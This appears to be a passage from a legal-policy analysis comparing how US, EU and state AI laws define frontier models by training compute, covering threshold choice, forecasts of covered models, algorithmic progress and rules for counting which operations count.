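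A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the arguments are good enough (EY, 2025). Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes the task as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which is the natural way to rebut a presumption about capabilities.

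A rebuttable presumption corrects both kinds of error that the executive order's placeholder left uncorrected, but it needs a regulator that can evaluate models. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Commission, and California developers classify their own models. The EU test also becomes harder to apply as the frontier advances. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations was among the most advanced when OpenAI released GPT-4. A new model trained with that much compute may now be well behind the frontier, so its developer has a good argument for exemption from the duties. If the threshold stays at 10^25, the Commission can expect more of these arguments over time.

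### From "or" to "and" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 shows how much depends on whether a definition joins its tests with "and" or "or". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, or if it was trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

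The bill included a performance test because training methods improve. If a developer could match a 2024 frontier model with a tenth of the compute a few years later, the bill would still cover the new model. As in the EU, meeting the compute threshold was sufficient but not necessary for coverage, though under this bill developers had to apply the performance test themselves.

That would have been difficult because no developer had publicly released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Maldonado names Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first. Developers would have had to compare their models with one that nobody could test, by extrapolating from smaller ones. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the bill would gradually cover smaller models of similar general ability, even ones that scored worse on any particular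 benchmark. They were right that the category would grow, because the standard of comparison was fixed in 2024 while ordinary models kept improving.

Senator Wiener replaced the performance test with a cost condition. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a newly trained model was covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. (A separate test applied to fine-tuned versions of covered models.) Exceeding the compute threshold was now necessary but no longer sufficient. According to *Legal Considerations*, the May version was meant to avoid missing capable models that used little compute, while the final version was meant to avoid covering cheap models that used a lot.

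At first the cost condition changed little. Foley & Lardner (2024) estimated that July that training with 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so the two numbers set roughly the same limit. They would have separated as computing became cheaper. If *p* is the price of one operation, the final version covers a newly trained model only if its training compute C satisfies

C > 10^26 and C > $100 million / *p*.

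Foley & Lardner's estimate implies a price of about $1 for 10^18 operations. At half that price, $100 million buys 2×10^26 operations, which becomes the real threshold. At a tenth of the price, the real threshold is 10^27. Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations would have put it at about 1.4×10^26 from the start. The bill also raised the dollar amount each year for inflation, so the threshold would have risen slightly faster. If computing became more expensive, however, the cost condition would have no effect and the threshold would stay at 10^26.

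Suppose the price falls to a quarter of its 2024 level, and three developers each train a model:

| Training run | Cost | May 2024 version ("or") | Final version ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^25 operations, as capable as the 2024 standard | $5 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2×10^26 operations | $50 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 6×10^26 operations | $150 million | Covered | Covered |

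The May version covers more developers as falling prices let more of them afford 10^26 operations and as better training methods let others' models meet the performance test. The final version covers only developers with at least $100 million to spend on a single model, however capable cheaper models become.

The cost condition also has a practical weakness. The bill used average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not claim that the computing had cost almost nothing. But the bill left the estimate to the developer, who only had to assess the cost "reasonably". Two honest developers with identical training runs near the threshold could reach different estimates, which is much less likely when they only count operations.

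Training cost is also a poor guide to danger. A model trained with 2×10^26 operations for $50 million is no safer than the same model trained for $200 million two years earlier. The better argument for a cost condition is that it spares small companies, but a legislature can do that by giving them lighter duties while still covering their models. SB 53, which has neither the performance test nor the cost condition, does this by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with high revenue.

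SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold from 2027, but not the dollar amount, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, the bill would not have covered newly trained models that cost less than $100 million. When a definition joins two conditions with "and" and a regulator can change only one, the regulator cannot extend the law to models that fail the other.

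### A separate line for biology

The placeholder in Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^23 operations if they had used "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA and protein sequences. This threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains that people could misuse biological design tools to create new pathogens or toxins, or to change a dangerous sequence slightly so that companies that make DNA to order would not recognise it.

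Soon after the order, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* compared nearly a hundred models with the threshold. One, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded it by a factor of six. The 6ND formula gives the same figure, 6×10^23 operations, for the model's 100 billion parameters and trillion training tokens. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have crossed it within a year or two.

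Epoch also found that the word "primarily" left a gap. Meta's Galactica, a language model trained on scientific text, used more than 10^23 operations and had biological databases in its training data, but they were not most of the data, so the lower threshold probably did not apply. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could learn from every known protein sequence and still have mostly text in its training data. Its developer would not have had to report it under either threshold, even if it was better at biology than a specialised model that had to be reported.

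A drafter could close this gap by counting only the operations spent on biological data. In a 10^25 run where a tenth of the tokens were biological, that would be about 10^24 operations, ten times the 10^23 threshold. But the rule would soon also cover large language models trained on ordinary scientific text. A model with a trillion parameters would use 10^23 operations on about 17 billion biological tokens, a tiny part of its training data. The drafter would have to decide whether training on that much biological data should require a report.

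Legislation also needs to define the domain. "Biological sequence data" leaves out small molecules, so the lower threshold would not have covered MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that generated designs for chemical agents, however much compute it used. Each domain needs its own threshold, supported by evidence about models in that field and revised as quickly as those models grow.

The duties also have to suit the developers. Epoch found that both companies and academic groups were training the largest biological models, and that most developers in its data released their models for anyone to download. A revenue condition would exempt many of these developers. A duty to secure a model against theft would make little sense if the model is already public.

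Commerce left biological models out of its 2024 proposal and planned a separate survey for them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. No later text in this comparison has a separate compute threshold for biology. The EU lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission considers when it designates a model. SB 53 covers help with biological weapons only when it comes from a frontier model, and its generality requirement would exclude a pure protein model of any size. A legislature adding a biological threshold to SB 53 would have to put it outside the definition of a foundation model.

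### New York's two definitions

New York's RAISE Act has had both kinds of definition. The text that the legislature passed in June 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) followed the final version of SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million.

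The Act specified more carefully than SB 1047 which costs counted. "Compute cost" covered only the final training run, not failed attempts or experiments. Like SB 1047, the Act did not require the model to be general, so a weather model would have qualified if it was large and expensive enough.

All the duties fell on a "large developer", someone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The spending condition was redundant for anyone who had trained a full-size frontier model, because a single such model had to cost that much, so it made a difference only to companies that distilled other people's models. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have needed 17 of them before it had any duties. The distillation clause therefore mainly extended large developers' duties to their own smaller models,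 and had little effect on start-ups that distilled someone else's.

Governor Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026. The original version was due to take effect 90 days after signature, so it seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

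The amending bill, in the version from the New York State Assembly (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with SB 53's chain of terms, almost word for word. The cost condition and the distillation clause disappeared, and the requirement of a foundation model came in. The changes move the boundary in both directions:

| Model | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
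|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1.5×10^26 operations, $60 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Weather model, 2×10^26 operations, $150 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Model distilled from a frontier model with 10^25 operations, $6 million | Covered | Not covered |

The amended Act also has two tiers of developer where the original had one. A company with little revenue that trains a frontier model now has to publish reports and notify the state of critical safety incidents. But the bill lets the attorney general seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that ignored these duties would break the law but not face a fine under that provision.

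Both printed bills give the threshold as "10º26", with an ordinal sign instead of an exponent mark, an error the redrafting did not correct. A court would still understand the meaning, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* prints 10^26. But a legislature using an exponent in a bill should check the printed version or write the number out in words. The amended definitions take effect on 1 January 2027.

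### The definitions compared

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Role of the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, broad definition (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Large general models with capabilities that pose a serious security risk | None |
| Executive Order 14110, placeholder (2023) | Revoked January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 if trained primarily on biological sequences | Necessary and sufficient within each category |
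| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force | General-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, or designated by the Commission | Above 10^25, creates a rebuttable presumption; not necessary |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Superseded by later amendments | Models above 10^26, or with performance equal to a 2024 model of that size | Sufficient, not necessary |
| SB 1047, final version | Vetoed September 2024 | Models above 10^26 that cost more than $100 million, and some fine-tuned versions | Necessary for newly trained models, not sufficient |
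| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Foundation models above 10^26 | Necessary, not sufficient |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 text | Signed December 2025, replaced March 2026 | Models above 10^26 that cost more than $100 million, and some models distilled from them | Necessary except for distilled models, not sufficient |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Enacted, takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
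| SB 315, Illinois | Enacted 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act, US Congress | Proposed | Models above 10^26, in wording close to SB 53's | Necessary, not sufficient |

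## Choosing the number

Researchers have not found an amount of compute at which models become dangerous, so neither 10^26 nor 10^25 marks such a point. A drafter can still choose where to set the threshold relative to existing models, and that choice largely determines who has duties when the law takes effect.

### Above, at or below the frontier

A threshold above the frontier (the largest training run to date) covers no existing model, even one that is already dangerous. Developers bear no compliance costs at first, and the government learns when someone attempts a larger run than any before. This suits legislators who accept the risks of today's models but don't know what the next generation will be able to do.

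If the threshold is set at the frontier, the law immediately covers the few leading developers, who are usually the ones legislators have in mind. But these developers exceed the threshold only narrowly, so one that learns to train an equally good model with half the compute may no longer be covered.

A threshold well below the frontier leaves room for such savings. It also covers older models and models from developers behind the frontier, which regulators already understand. The law therefore needs light duties or a way to release developers whose models turn out to be unremarkable, such as the EU's rebuttable presumption.

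A fixed threshold passes through all three positions as training runs grow. Drafters in 2023 could also assume that the largest training run would produce the most capable model. By late 2026 that was much less certain, and a threshold could be lower than the compute used in the largest training runs but higher than the compute used to train many of the most capable models.

### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

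President Biden's advisers set the threshold in Executive Order 14110 above the compute used to train any existing general-purpose model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, then the leading model, took about a fifth of the threshold amount, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, about half. Hooker complained that nobody had justified the figure, and Maldonado finds "no strong technical basis" for it or for the EU's. The best explanation is that no company would have to report on an existing general-purpose model, but the government would hear about the next generation.

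By the time state legislators copied the threshold, at least one model had exceeded it. In 2023, the threshold was about five times the compute of the leading model. When California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, it was less than a quarter of the compute of Grok-3, the first model known to exceed it.

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations because it had to single out the most advanced models. The European Commission explained at the time that this captured GPT-4 and probably Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well. Epoch AI's estimates agree, and they put a third model, Inflection-2, exactly at the threshold, since its developer reported 10^25 operations. The American threshold is ten times higher because the Americans wanted notice of future models, while the Europeans wanted to regulate the best existing ones. The gap is therefore little evidence of how much compute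 is dangerous.

### How many models a fixed line covers

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers including Mistral, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. It could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that level. It had numerical estimates for 25 of the 33, and only two were above 10^26: Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it labelled the Claude estimate speculative. The list is now out of date. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch AI's count later rose by more than 18 models in about 12 days, though a change in counting methods may explain part of the increase.

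Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how fast the number of models covered by compute thresholds will grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from Epoch AI's data on models released between 2017 and 2023. They ran many simulations of how each later year's releases would be distributed by training compute, and counted the releases above each threshold. They also counted models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date.

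Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the other models are distributed below that run as they were from 2010 to 2024. In the middle scenario, the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the biggest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, compared with $30 billion in the low scenario and $1 trillion in the high one.

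| Forecast | What it counts | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | Models above 10^25 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2028 | Models above 10^26 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Kumar and Manning, each year from 2025 to 2028 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 | |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 | About 30 | 10–80 |
| Epoch AI, 2030 | Models above 10^26 | 235 | 61–528 |
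| Epoch AI, 2030 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 11 | 3–56 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its low scenario to its high one. The two forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch AI's count grew steadily from 30 to 235, it would reach about 120 at the end of 2028, above Kumar and Manning's median but within their interval.

These numbers count models rather than regulated companies, and one developer may train several models. They also leave out some models that a statute might cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made the second by further training the first, and it counts only "notable" models that the public knows about. Counting only notable models excludes many models far below the frontier. At 10^23 operations, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models, of which only 156 were notable.

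Even so, a legislature that adopts 10^26 because it covers a handful of models should expect it to cover dozens within a few years. That is tolerable if developers only have to publish a short report, but a regulator that had to examine every model itself would soon need many more staff or a higher threshold.

### What a fixed line misses

A higher threshold would also make it easier for highly capable models to fall below it. Developers keep finding better model designs, training data and training methods, so a given level of capability takes less and less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress.

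The standard estimate of its speed is from Ho and colleagues, whose *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. If a capability takes C₀ operations today, then after *t* months it takes

C = C₀ × 2^(−*t*/8),

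and it falls below a threshold T after 8 × log₂(C₀/T) months. A capability that takes 3×10^26 operations today would therefore be available below 10^26 in about 13 months. One that takes 10^27 would follow this path:

| December of | Compute needed | Covered at 10^26? | Covered at 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 3.5×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.3×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
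| 2029 | 4.4×10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2030 | 1.6×10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2031 | 5.5×10^24 | No | No |

At this rate, a threshold ten times lower gives the legislature about 27 more months. By the same calculation, about 38 months after the executive order, a developer could use about 4×10^24 operations to achieve what would have taken 10^26 in October 2023. That is below even the EU's threshold.

The true rate may now be faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, measured after pre-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better methods, larger runs or both could explain the change, so it does not give a new halving time. One guess, in the forum post *My picture of the present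 in AI*, is that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% to 80% of all AI progress. At Ho's rate, the share would be only about 40% if compute grew 4.6-fold a year. If the halving time has shortened to four months, the 10^27 capability in the table would be available below 10^26 by early 2028.

Averages of this kind are a rough guide to any particular danger, because the compute needed for one ability may fall much faster than the compute needed for another. Leading developers also keep their best methods secret for a while, so they will probably be the first to build highly capable models below a fixed threshold.

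### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to the same page, the figure includes post-training, so the low number is not the result of leaving out reinforcement learning.

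IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the rest of the statement. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. Progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish thought compute still mattered, but that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

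Developers normally keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. His statement is good evidence because he was in a position to know, but it also served Anthropic's interests, since the company was already asking for a lower threshold.

McCandlish's statement leaves out much that a drafter would want to know. McCandlish did not say which models were below the line or give a figure for any of them, only that some used considerably less. "Most" also allows for the largest models to be above it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's page, points out that the statement is consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, and guesses that the first Fable 5 took 3×10^26. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes an earlier guess of about 10^27 for Mythos by the researcher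 Ryan Greenblatt. McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts compute for a model it built from an earlier one, which could determine whether that model is above or below the line.

The disclosure also casts some doubt on the forecasts. Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, assuming that the leading companies would keep enlarging their training runs at the old rate. If other developers have saved compute as Anthropic has, the count is probably lower. McCandlish has not seen competitors' figures but believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. If so, the forecast may be more accurate for the other developers.

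### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the bill's 10^26 threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed 10^25 for large developers, a change since proposed in California too. It based the number on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. It added that this amount might fall further and that a government agency should review the criteria at least once a year.

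The best-known critic is David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration. On 17 October, after Anthropic's draft bill had leaked, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, Sacks argued that 10^25 is about a hundred times below leading models, which take roughly 10^27 operations, so the rules would reach developers of less capable models. Sacks also argued that large companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

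The hundredfold gap may be right for the very largest runs, but McCandlish's disclosure four days later showed that it is wrong for most of the Claude models of 2026, which took less than ten times 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would exclude all of these models, including some at the frontier in capability, so covering them through compute requires a lower number.

The threshold could be set between 10^25 and 10^26. Legislators have used powers of ten so far, but a statute could also use 3×10^25. At Ho's rate, that would gain about 14 months over a threshold of 10^26, compared with 27 months for 10^25. Whether 3×10^25 would be low enough depends on how far below 10^26 the Claude models were, which Anthropic has not published.

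Sacks is right that start-ups can afford 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost at about $7 million in 2024, and both Mistral and Inflection had already trained models at or above that level. Anthropic answers that its test also requires a developer to exceed the framework's minimum for AI revenue or research spending. McCandlish added that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because its efficient training leaves more of its models between the two thresholds.

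The framework's revenue minimum excludes small start-ups, but it only partly solves the problem of computing getting cheaper. Training a model with 10^25 operations will eventually be a modest expense for any large software company. A company with $600 million in AI revenue, which is above the minimum, could then come under rules meant for frontier developers by training one unremarkable model for a few million dollars. It would have no duties if the threshold were 10^26 operations.

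Sacks was also attacking a bill, whereas the size test is in the framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement in which Anthony Cimino of Anthropic described the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill dropped or weakened the size test, the objection about start-ups would be much stronger.

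### Tying the line to the largest run

A legislature could instead set a relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. The threshold would rise with the frontier without any further action by the legislature, and the number of new models it covers would stay manageable, at a steady 14 to 16 a year by Kumar and Manning's figures.

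Epoch AI's list shows how this might have worked. Before February 2025 the largest run with a numerical estimate was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5×10^25, so the line would have been 5×10^24. Grok-3 would then have raised it to 4.6×10^25. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 3.4×10^25. The old line would have covered it but the new one would not, only because a competitor had trained a larger model. By mid-2025 the rule would have covered six of the 25 models with numerical estimates, compared with two for a fixed line at 10^26, but it would have left out GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

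A developer would have trouble knowing such a line in advance. The line can only rise, because the largest run to date can only grow, so a developer that plans a run below the current line can be sure of staying outside the law. But if the planned run is above the line, the developer can't know whether a competitor will raise the line before the run ends, and may take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

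Secrecy is a harder problem. Suppose a developer plans a run of 8×10^25 operations. The law applies if the largest run to date took 5×10^26, which puts the threshold at 5×10^25, but not if it took 10^27, which puts the threshold at 10^26. Outside guesses about the compute used to train Anthropic's models differ by at least a factor of two. Only a regulator with confidential figures from every leading developer could announce the threshold, and a precise announcement would reveal the size of the largest run to everyone else.

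Relative thresholds also make the efficiency problem worse. If the threshold rises with the largest training run, at 4.6-fold a year, while the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the ratio between them grows 13-fold a year. If the threshold starts at 10^26 operations, a capability that takes 3×10^26 today would fall below it in about five months, compared with 13 months for a fixed threshold. This is acceptable if the law exists to give regulators an early look at unfamiliar models, because they will have studied that capability by then. If the law exists to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the existence of larger models does not justify lifting the duties.

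A legislature could base the threshold on a model's loss instead of its training compute. Loss reflects better methods as well as bigger runs, and OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested it as one basis for limits that AI companies would set themselves. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss after pre-training does not depend on reinforcement learning. It therefore misses the part of training where developers have recently added much of their compute. OpenAI also measured its loss on private code, so another company could not use that scale to check its own model. The EU's comparison with the most advanced models avoids both problems but requires someone to judge capabilities.

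A fixed number works better for a duty that begins before or during training, because a developer can compare it with its own plans without knowing anyone else's. The relative measure is more useful to whoever revises that number, because it shows how far the threshold has fallen behind the largest training runs. It does not show whether the most capable models are still above the threshold.

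## Stating which operations count

A developer can tell whether its model meets a compute threshold only if the law specifies which operations count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on additional data, counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers also use large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, on generating training data and on runs they later abandon, and drafters have to decide whether each of these counts.

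### One model, several totals

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and the chips reach 40% of that speed on average. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the standard hardware-based estimate:

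C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (not the number of parameters, as in 6ND), L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the utilisation. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the main run took

C = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2×10^25 FLOP.

The developer then spends 3×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning. It has also used 2×10^25 to generate synthetic data, meaning training material written by an AI model, and 4×10^25 on runs that it abandoned. The total depends on what the law counts:

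| What the law counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 6.2×10^25 | No |
| Main run and reinforcement learning | 9.2×10^25 | No |
| Main run, reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 1.12×10^26 | Yes |
| Main run, reinforcement learning and abandoned runs | 1.32×10^26 | Yes |
| All four | 1.52×10^26 | Yes |

The model is the same in every row, but its developer has duties under SB 53 only in the last three. In the EU, the main run alone exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but the inclusion rule still matters for smaller models. With the same proportions, a model with a main run of about 5.5×10^24 would reach 10^25 under the third rule.

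### How the texts settle it

According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the compute count "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation", and its preamble gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission had not published a revised version by May 2026.

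*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a somewhat different method. Under this method, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. A year earlier, Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study, had recommended with Koessler that only pre-training be counted.

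| Item | SB 53 | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, unless the data are publicly accessible | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Abandoned runs | Not mentioned | Do not count if they only taught the researchers something | Do not count |
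| Merged models | Not mentioned | Compute behind all the combined weights counts | Same, with any shared base counted once |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not mentioned | Does not count | Does not count |
| Testing the finished model | Not mentioned | Does not count | Does not count |

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Under SB 53's clause, the example totals 9.2×10^25 operations. Without the clause, a developer could stay below the threshold by moving compute from the main training run to reinforcement learning.

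The clause also makes the count cumulative after release. If the developer publishes an improved version every quarter and spends 3×10^24 operations on each, the third update brings the total to 1.01×10^26 and makes the model a frontier model, although no single update was large. The European Commission likewise treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run, including work done after release, as part of the same model's life. It expects developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total.

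SB 53 leaves some doubt about what "material" means, because a developer might argue that each of many small updates was immaterial. A drafter can prevent this argument by counting all training that changes the model's parameters, however small the update.

A drafter should also specify that reinforcement learning includes generating the attempts the model learns from, since this can take far more compute than the learning itself. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4×10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on the result. A rule limited to parameter updates would have excluded more than 99% of the compute. SB 53's wording probably covers generating attempts, because it refers to computing *for* reinforcement learning, but a few more words would make this certain.

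### Synthetic data

In the example, counting the compute used to generate synthetic data raises the total from 9.2×10^25 to 1.12×10^26 operations. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. California could argue that "shall include" introduces an incomplete list and that the developer used this compute to train the model. The developer could answer that the legislature listed the later stages it wanted to count and left this one out. Both arguments are reasonable, so the developer cannot tell whether the law applies.

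The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because it needed them to find the ten. Counting discarded data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer in the example kept a tenth of the synthetic data it generated. If the law counted only that tenth, synthetic data would add 2×10^24 operations and the total would be 9.4×10^25, below the threshold.

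The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That is sensible for AI-written text that a developer collects from the web. But a developer that generated its own data could exclude the compute used to generate it by publishing the data, which would bring the example back to 9.2×10^25. A statute can close this gap by counting the compute used to generate any data that the developer produced or commissioned, even if the data is public.

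Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They argue that such data resembles human-written text because any developer can train on it, and that auditors can hardly tell which model generated it. They also don't want to treat a company that generates data itself differently from one that buys it, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble suggests otherwise.

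A law that counts the compute used to generate synthetic data can treat companies that make their own data and companies that buy it equally by counting purchased data too. The buyer would then need a figure from its supplier or a way to estimate one. A model uses about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates, so generating 10 trillion tokens with a model that has a trillion active parameters takes about 2×10^25 operations. The difficulty of auditing these figures is a better reason for caution than the risk of unequal treatment. But if a law leaves synthetic data out, developers can shift compute to generating it, just as they could shift compute to reinforcement learning if that were left out.

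### Abandoned runs and merged models

There is more agreement about failed experiments, which the Commission and Erben and colleagues both exclude because they contribute only what researchers learn from them. If a law counted them, two developers with identical models could have different duties because one had more failed experiments.

Sometimes, however, a developer continues from the saved parameters, or weights, of a run it has otherwise abandoned. The European Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that go into the new model. If 10^25 of the 4×10^25 operations in the example produced the developer's starting weights, the total under SB 53's other rules would rise from 9.2×10^25 to 1.02×10^26. SB 53 refers to "the original training run" in the singular, so a developer could argue that only the second run counts. A clause covering every operation that contributed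 to the final weights, in whichever run, would rule out this argument.

The same wording covers merged models, which developers make by averaging or otherwise combining the weights of several models. A drafter should add that each operation counts once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6×10^25 operations, makes two specialised versions of it with a further 1.5×10^25 each, and merges them. The merged model took 9×10^25 operations to make, but adding the full totals of the two versions would count the base twice and give 1.5×10^26.

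Erben and colleagues make an exception for models that a developer assembles from several existing models and then trains further, for which they would use the compute total of the largest component. A model combined from ten models trained with 10^25 operations each would count as 10^25, although the developer had used 10^26. They reason that the combined model mainly draws on abilities its parts already have, but they concede that a developer could use the rule to hide compute. Adding the components' compute together, as the Commission does, is safer and needs no separate rule.

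### Compute spent by an earlier developer

Many companies build on models that someone else trained. Suppose company A releases a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, and company B fine-tunes it with another 2×10^25. California's SB 53 counts the original training run, so B's version totals 1.1×10^26 operations and is a frontier model because it exceeds the 10^26 threshold. But AGORA's text of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used that much compute itself.

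A court could instead count A's compute toward B's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the rules for counting compute. That reading would have a much worse effect in other cases, because anyone who fine-tuned a model trained with 3×10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, even a student who used a single chip for an afternoon.

SB 1047 avoided both results with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Under AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then had a developer's duties. The original developer remained responsible for smaller changes, as its duties extended to "covered model derivatives".

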